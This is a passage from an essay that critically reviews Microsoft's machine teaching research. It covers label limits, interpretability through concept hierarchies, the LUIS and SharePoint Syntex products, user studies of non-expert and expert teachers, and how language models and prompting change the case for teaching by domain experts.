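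A linear model can give a useless feature a weight of zero, so adding one is much less risky. If *d* features are enough to separate the classes, an ideal teacher never needs more than *d* + 1 labels. Under the error-driven rule, the limit is 2(*d* + 1). The teacher first needs at most *d* + 1 labelled examples to prove that no linear model can fit them using only the first *d* − 1 features. The same examples also prove this for the smaller sets of features used along the way, so no others are needed for this step. Specifying the final concept takes up to *d* + 1 more labels.

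So for linear models the rule at most doubles the limit on labels. The teacher of ICE's cooking classifier used 68 features, which would make the limit 138 labels, but gave 767. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since that teacher's features didn't separate the classes perfectly, but they give an idea of how much a real teacher differs from the one the theory assumes.

That teacher knows the algorithm, the target concept and every object in the collection, and never mislabels anything. Meek and colleagues acknowledge that such a teacher has no reason to follow the rule. It can only hinder them, because once the features are sufficient, it forbids adding another that would reduce the number of labels needed. The argument for the rule is that real teachers sometimes choose bad features, or think of good ones only after looking at an error. The analysis models neither, and the researchers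 concluded that the rule was worth testing on people.

### Black boxes with names

Simard and colleagues also base their claim about interpretability on decomposition. They argue that each concept in a hierarchy may be a black box as long as the hierarchy itself is transparent. If the gardening classifier wrongly rejects a page, the teacher can look at the score from each sub-concept and might find that "botanical garden" wrongly gave a high score. The teacher can then review that sub-concept's labels and features without changing the rest. Simard debated interpretability with LeCun and Caruana at a 2017 conference (NIPS, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*, 2017).

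Simard proposes version control that saves a concept's labels, features and schema together, so that another person can rebuild the model later. If someone retrains a sub-concept that other teams use, those teams' models keep the old version until the teams choose to update. This is meant to address "ML litter", old models that nobody can reproduce or dares to switch off.

The argument is convincing about maintenance but weaker about understanding. The teacher names a classifier for what it is meant to detect, but the model may have learned something else. The "botanical garden" classifier might detect pages with ticket prices, and would then also fire on a flower show's page. Reviewing its labels could reveal this, but only if such a page has been labeled. The 2017 paper reports no test of whether people find errors faster with a hierarchy than without one.

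### From LUIS to SharePoint

The best-known product to use these ideas was LUIS (Language Understanding), an online service for building models that identify what a user wants from a short text. Customers including UPS and Progressive Insurance used it for customer service bots. Riham Mansour, who was responsible for LUIS, told Microsoft that customers could provide four or five examples of a question and the important keywords, instead of listing every way to ask it. Another group used the machine teaching tools to build web page extractors that ran in Bing Local.

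Simard had started in the research division because he worried that a product group would demand immediate results. By 2019 he thought the value was no longer in question, and the team moved to Office. In 2020 Microsoft launched SharePoint Syntex, an add-on to its document storage system. Patton wrote in *Announcing SharePoint Syntex* (2020) that Syntex "mainstreams machine teaching" and that its document models built on those of Language Understanding. Naomi Moneypenny, the product director, said in Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft on How SharePoint Syntex Uses AI To Address Content Management Woes* (2020) that users would give Syntex about five examples of a document and a counter-example, and explain what to look for.

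These explanations closely resemble ICE's features. Microsoft's *Explanations in document understanding* describes three types: a list of phrases, a pattern such as the format of an email address, and a rule about how close one explanation must be to another. Someone sorting medical referrals might enter the phrase "referring doctor".

Microsoft shut down LUIS on 31 March 2026 and directed users to its successor, Conversational Language Understanding. That service will also close, in March 2029, and Microsoft recommends using the general-purpose models on its Foundry platform for new projects. The successor already has an option that lets users describe each intent in words to a large language model, without labelling any data. The teachable document models have lasted longer. In documentation from January 2026, Microsoft still describes a classifier that uses "machine teaching" and trains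 on five to ten files, including negative examples.

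## Should domain experts, rather than machine learning experts, guide model building?

Simard and colleagues based much of their case for domain experts on how many there are. In 2017 they put the number of machine learning experts in the tens of thousands, data scientists and analysts in the hundreds of thousands, and domain experts in the tens of millions. They saw a need for millions of small custom models, far more than the first two groups could build. They thought training more data scientists, though helpful, was the wrong path because data scientists are expensive and their time is better spent on other work. They wanted as many machine teachers as there were software engineers, then almost 20 million.

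They also argued that building a custom model mostly takes knowledge of the subject. Someone who handles insurance claims can pick out a claim that belongs in a class, find a similar one that doesn't, and explain the difference. If the tool takes care of the learning algorithm, the model loses some accuracy, but building it doesn't require a machine learning expert.

The headcounts are unsourced order-of-magnitude estimates, but the gap between them is so wide that a tenfold error would hardly matter. The argument is weaker in assuming that domain experts can teach. The 2017 paper assigns the whole process to one person with "domain and teaching knowledge", and Simard told Microsoft Research in 2019 that "not all humans will be good machine teachers" and that they would need some education and practice with the tool. If only one domain expert in a hundred could teach well, the tens of millions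 of potential teachers would shrink to hundreds of thousands, about the number of data scientists who already existed.

Simard and colleagues also accepted that some tasks don't need a teacher. Besides click prediction, they listed computer vision, speech, genomics and financial forecasting, where labels are so plentiful that the data can show which features work.

### Teaching a robot to buy a car

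In *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016) separated teaching skill from subject knowledge by telling people exactly what to teach. They recruited 481 participants online. In one task, cars cost between $10,000 and $30,000, and the participant had to teach a robot that any price up to $19,000 was acceptable. The robot was already programmed to expect a cut-off, so two examples were enough: $19,000 is acceptable and $19,001 is not. In the other task, acceptable prices ran from $1,260 to $1,360, and four examples at the edges of the range were enough.

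When the computer chose every example, it needed 14 answers to find the cut-off and 26 to find the range. When people chose the examples, about a third in each task gave the smallest possible set. But 15 of 38 people in the cut-off task and 22 of 37 in the range task stopped before they had given the robot enough information. They knew the concept perfectly, so they probably misunderstood how the robot learned. Some thought it also needed a typical price from the middle of the range. One person in a pilot entered every acceptable price.

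This is a problem for the idea that a tool can hide the algorithm, but Suh and colleagues found two remedies. One was to let the person start with up to two or four examples, depending on the task, and then have the computer ask questions until it had the answer. People then gave an average of 6.6 labels for the cut-off and 13.1 for the range, about half of what the computer needed alone. In the range task, the computer took 14 questions just to find one acceptable price, which a person could provide immediately. Even if the person's examples are useless, the total number of labels can't exceed twice what the computer would need alone.

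The other remedy was to show people good teaching sets for different prices, such as $20,000 and $20,001 for a limit of $20,000. In every condition, this raised the share of people who gave the smallest possible set. In the range task, a step-by-step explanation with three short quizzes worked better. Some people who saw only the examples said they just copied the pattern. So people can learn some teaching skill in minutes, at least for a learner this simple.

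The label counts exaggerate the savings, though. In the range task, people answered the computer's questions at 17.3 labels a minute but came up with their own examples at only 2.8 a minute, so both methods took about a minute. The researchers also excluded 59 participants who had mislabelled something. And the robot could detect when it had enough examples to identify the price range, which no program can do for a concept like what counts as a recipe.

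### Novices with a real tool

In *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019) came closer to testing the kind of tool Simard had in mind. Their system, MATE, let users search a pool of 90,000 news articles and blog posts, label them and create features from word lists. They gave 24 people with little or no knowledge of machine learning about 15 minutes of training videos and a quiz. Each then had 45 minutes to build a classifier for articles about travel. Some got pop-up hints based on how experienced machine teachers work. Three people from the group that had developed machine teaching did the same task for comparison.

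The median F1 score was 0.22 for novices without hints, 0.24 for novices with hints and 0.29 for the experienced teachers. The difference between the two novice groups could easily be chance. All the models were poor, although Wall and colleagues called the novices' models "comparable" to the experienced teachers'. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.29 means about seven in ten articles marked as travel are mislabeled. The researchers hadn't expected good models after 45 minutes, and a test that short can't show whether novices would keep up over a full day. It didn't test subject knowledge either, because participants could ask whether an article counted as travel.

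Before this, Wall and colleagues had watched six other experienced teachers spend 35 minutes building a classifier for articles about films and television. None strictly followed the 2017 teaching procedure. All six labelled articles the model was uncertain about, a method Simard and colleagues had dismissed as trivial. None fixed every training error as it appeared, and they generally tolerated errors on up to a fifth of their labels. Only one checked the model on a fresh batch of articles. The others said checking was important but they had run out of time.

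Novices with ordinary tools seem to check even less. In *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018) interviewed 14 people without formal training who were building models for their own purposes, along with 10 consultants. They also surveyed 98 other non-experts. Almost all the non-experts judged a model only by its percentage accuracy, which is nearly useless for a rare class. None mentioned concern about how the model would do on new data, and some deployed it as soon as the accuracy "looked good". When a model did badly, most just added more data, and none had ever removed a feature.

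Most of these people were programmers, so they had little trouble with code. But they tended to skip deciding what to predict, which the consultants considered the hardest part and spent up to two months on. A botanist, for example, planned to detect plant health from video because biologists already collected such video. Some projects did well anyway. One man built a detector for household noises, such as the ding of his microwave, that worked only in his own home, which was all he needed.

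*Addressing UX Practitioners' Challenges in Designing ML Applications* is more encouraging about choosing the task. In that 2023 study, user interface designers built models themselves. Even those with no machine learning experience were able to fit the models and data to users' goals and foresee ethical risks.

Simard could fairly reply that the people Yang and colleagues interviewed didn't have his tools. ICE brings up errors for review, although the scores it displays can mislead. Yang and colleagues proposed that users pick test cases before training the model, and that the tool warn them if, for instance, all their cases are positive. They had not yet tested this design.

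### Finding what the model can't see

People seem to have a clearer advantage in finding errors. *AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019), which Simard co-wrote, describes a screen that shows unlabelled pages as dots inside a ring. The user places "anchors" on the ring, each standing for a concept such as "restaurant menu", and pages similar to that concept move towards its anchor. If a recipe classifier has accepted one of the pages near "restaurant menu", the colour of its dot stands out. The user might open it and find a catering company's page, a kind they had never considered.

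In the first study, 16 employees of a large software company spent about 20 minutes looking for pages that a cooking classifier got wrong. The researchers had weakened the classifier by removing 25 of its 37 features. It misclassified 25.5% of the unlabelled pages, and nearly all of these errors came from feature blindness, which more labels would not fix.

Nearly half of the pages that uncertainty sampling picked were errors, but only 8.7% of its picks were cases of feature blindness, compared with 24% of the whole pool. A model can be confidently wrong about a page if it has no feature for what makes that page different. Fifteen of the 16 participants found feature blindness at a higher rate than any automatic method.

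The researchers then restored all 37 features and retrained the classifier on the pages each participant had found. Every participant's pages produced a better model than uncertainty sampling did, but only three participants beat random sampling. The task favored random sampling, though, because half the pages were about cooking.

All three of those participants were among the eight who built models frequently or had a doctorate in the field. If experience made no difference, this would happen about 10% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that experience matters. The one participant who did worse than the automatic methods at finding errors was also among the eight.

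In the second study, 14 other people built classifiers from scratch for newsgroup messages about cars and gun politics, with 20 minutes for each classifier. Each person used AnchorViz for one topic and uncertainty sampling with keyword search for the other.

| | Cars | Gun politics |
|---|---|---|
| Average labels, AnchorViz | 25 | 27 |
| Average labels, uncertainty sampling and search | 36 | 48 |
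| Test accuracy, AnchorViz | 79% | 69% |
| Test accuracy, uncertainty sampling and search | 79% | 68% |

Suh and colleagues present the lower number of labels as a saving, but everyone worked for 20 minutes either way, so AnchorViz didn't save time. The group was too small to test whether the differences were statistically significant. Every participant in the second study had to know the basics of machine learning, so the results provide little evidence about domain experts who don't.

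Perhaps the most interesting finding is that only one of the 14 people thought of a concept for a feature from memory ("DMV", the US office that registers cars). The others got their ideas from messages they were reading. One saw "founding fathers" and then thought of "second amendment". If this is typical, an expert asked to write down everything relevant in advance will miss a lot.

### Writing a book

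In the 2019 interview, Simard made his strongest claim about the need for teaching by imagining a much harder task, training a machine to write a book from a scenario. The machine would be shown some scenarios paired with good books and others paired with garbage. He said whole buildings full of such pairs wouldn't be enough, because there are vastly more ways to do the task badly than to do it well. People can do it because they have already learned about words, sentences, paragraphs and characters, each building on the last. He compared faith in labelled pairs to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained learning through stimulus and response.

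Today's language models can turn a short outline into a book-length manuscript. Simard's task required only ordinary writing ability, since he said that everyone in his building could do it. Nobody had to break book writing down into lessons on paragraphs or metaphors before the models could learn it. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text, roughly the next word, in an enormous collection of existing writing. Formally, that is also learning from input-output pairs, with the preceding text as the input and the next word as the output. The models are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a person has to break a complex skill into parts before a machine can learn it.

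Simard had in mind examples that pair a whole manuscript with a verdict of "book" or "garbage", which carries at most one bit of information. With next-word prediction, a novel of 100,000 words provides a language model with about 100,000 training examples, and the answers are already in the text. Predicting words well also requires spelling, grammar and some grasp of who the characters are. The models may therefore build complex skills from simple ones much as Simard described, but without a teacher setting the order. Developers then usually train them further on example answers and human ratings, so people still contribute to the training.

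Simard's exception for abundant data covers this kind of training, but it applies to many more problems than it seemed to. He said in the interview that the knowledge for custom problems has to come from a teacher because the data doesn't exist. However, general text contains much of what custom tasks require, such as what a recipe or a price quote looks like. Someone at a company still has to supply its private definition of a quote, which general text doesn't contain.

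Simard wanted something between the expert systems of the 1980s, which he described as all features and no labels, and deep learning, which he described as the reverse. He believed he was right, but said the possibility that he was leading people the wrong way kept him up at night.

### Instructions in plain words

People seem to want to teach with more than labels and word lists. In *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?* (2019), Ramos, Ng and colleagues had researchers play a learning system while 20 participants taught it to label documents as "food" or "business". The participants gave examples and also made up rules, such as checking the title for food-related words first. Some said how much a piece of evidence should count, for instance that a set of words made a label 90% certain. MATE had no way to accept such rules.

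In *Interactive machine teaching* (2020), Ramos, Meek, Simard and colleagues argued that tools should build on people's natural ability to teach. They built a teaching environment, watched non-experts use it, and ended the paper with six open research challenges.

Simard wanted to feed labelling guidelines directly into the machine, and language models now largely make this possible. A user can write "a page is a recipe if it lists ingredients and gives steps for preparing them", and the model will classify pages without any new labels or training. This supports Simard's view that a domain expert can build a classifier without a machine learning expert, but it also makes much of what his tools provide unnecessary, especially the dictionaries.

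Labelled examples still help even when users can describe a concept in conversation. *Modeling Collaborator* (2024) describes a way to build image classifiers for subjective concepts partly through conversation. An earlier approach, Agile Modeling, required at least 30 minutes of repetitive labelling per classifier. The newer system reduced the number of images the user had to label from 2,000 to 100, plus some exchanges in plain language.

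*Agile Deliberation* (2026) gives one reason some of this work will probably remain. Interviews with professional content moderators found that people often start with a vague idea of a concept and have to refine it. The paper's system first helps the user split the concept into a hierarchy of sub-concepts, then shows borderline images and uses the user's reactions to bring the classifier closer to what they want. These steps are very similar to the decomposition and error review in Simard's procedure, but their main purpose is to help users work out what they mean. Better instruction-following can't replace that, because a model that follows a definition perfectly will also follow the parts its author would change after seeing a few hard cases.

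Both systems deal with images, so they are only indirect evidence about the text tasks that ICE and PICL handled. But the machine learning experts who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, had similar trouble with text.

Domain experts also need to examine errors to find what the model hasn't learned. In 2017, Simard and colleagues warned that models trained on unlabelled text fit the most common usage, so they may misinterpret a rare misspelling that matters in one field. A domain expert can now correct such a mistake with one sentence in the prompt, but only after noticing it.

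Prompting can make that less likely. ICE users had at least some of their own labels to test a model on, but someone who writes a prompt can have a working classifier in a minute with no labelled pages to test it on. If the class is rare, most of the pages it accepts may be false alarms. The user can discover this by checking 50 of the accepted pages, but the non-experts Yang and colleagues studied rarely thought to run such checks.
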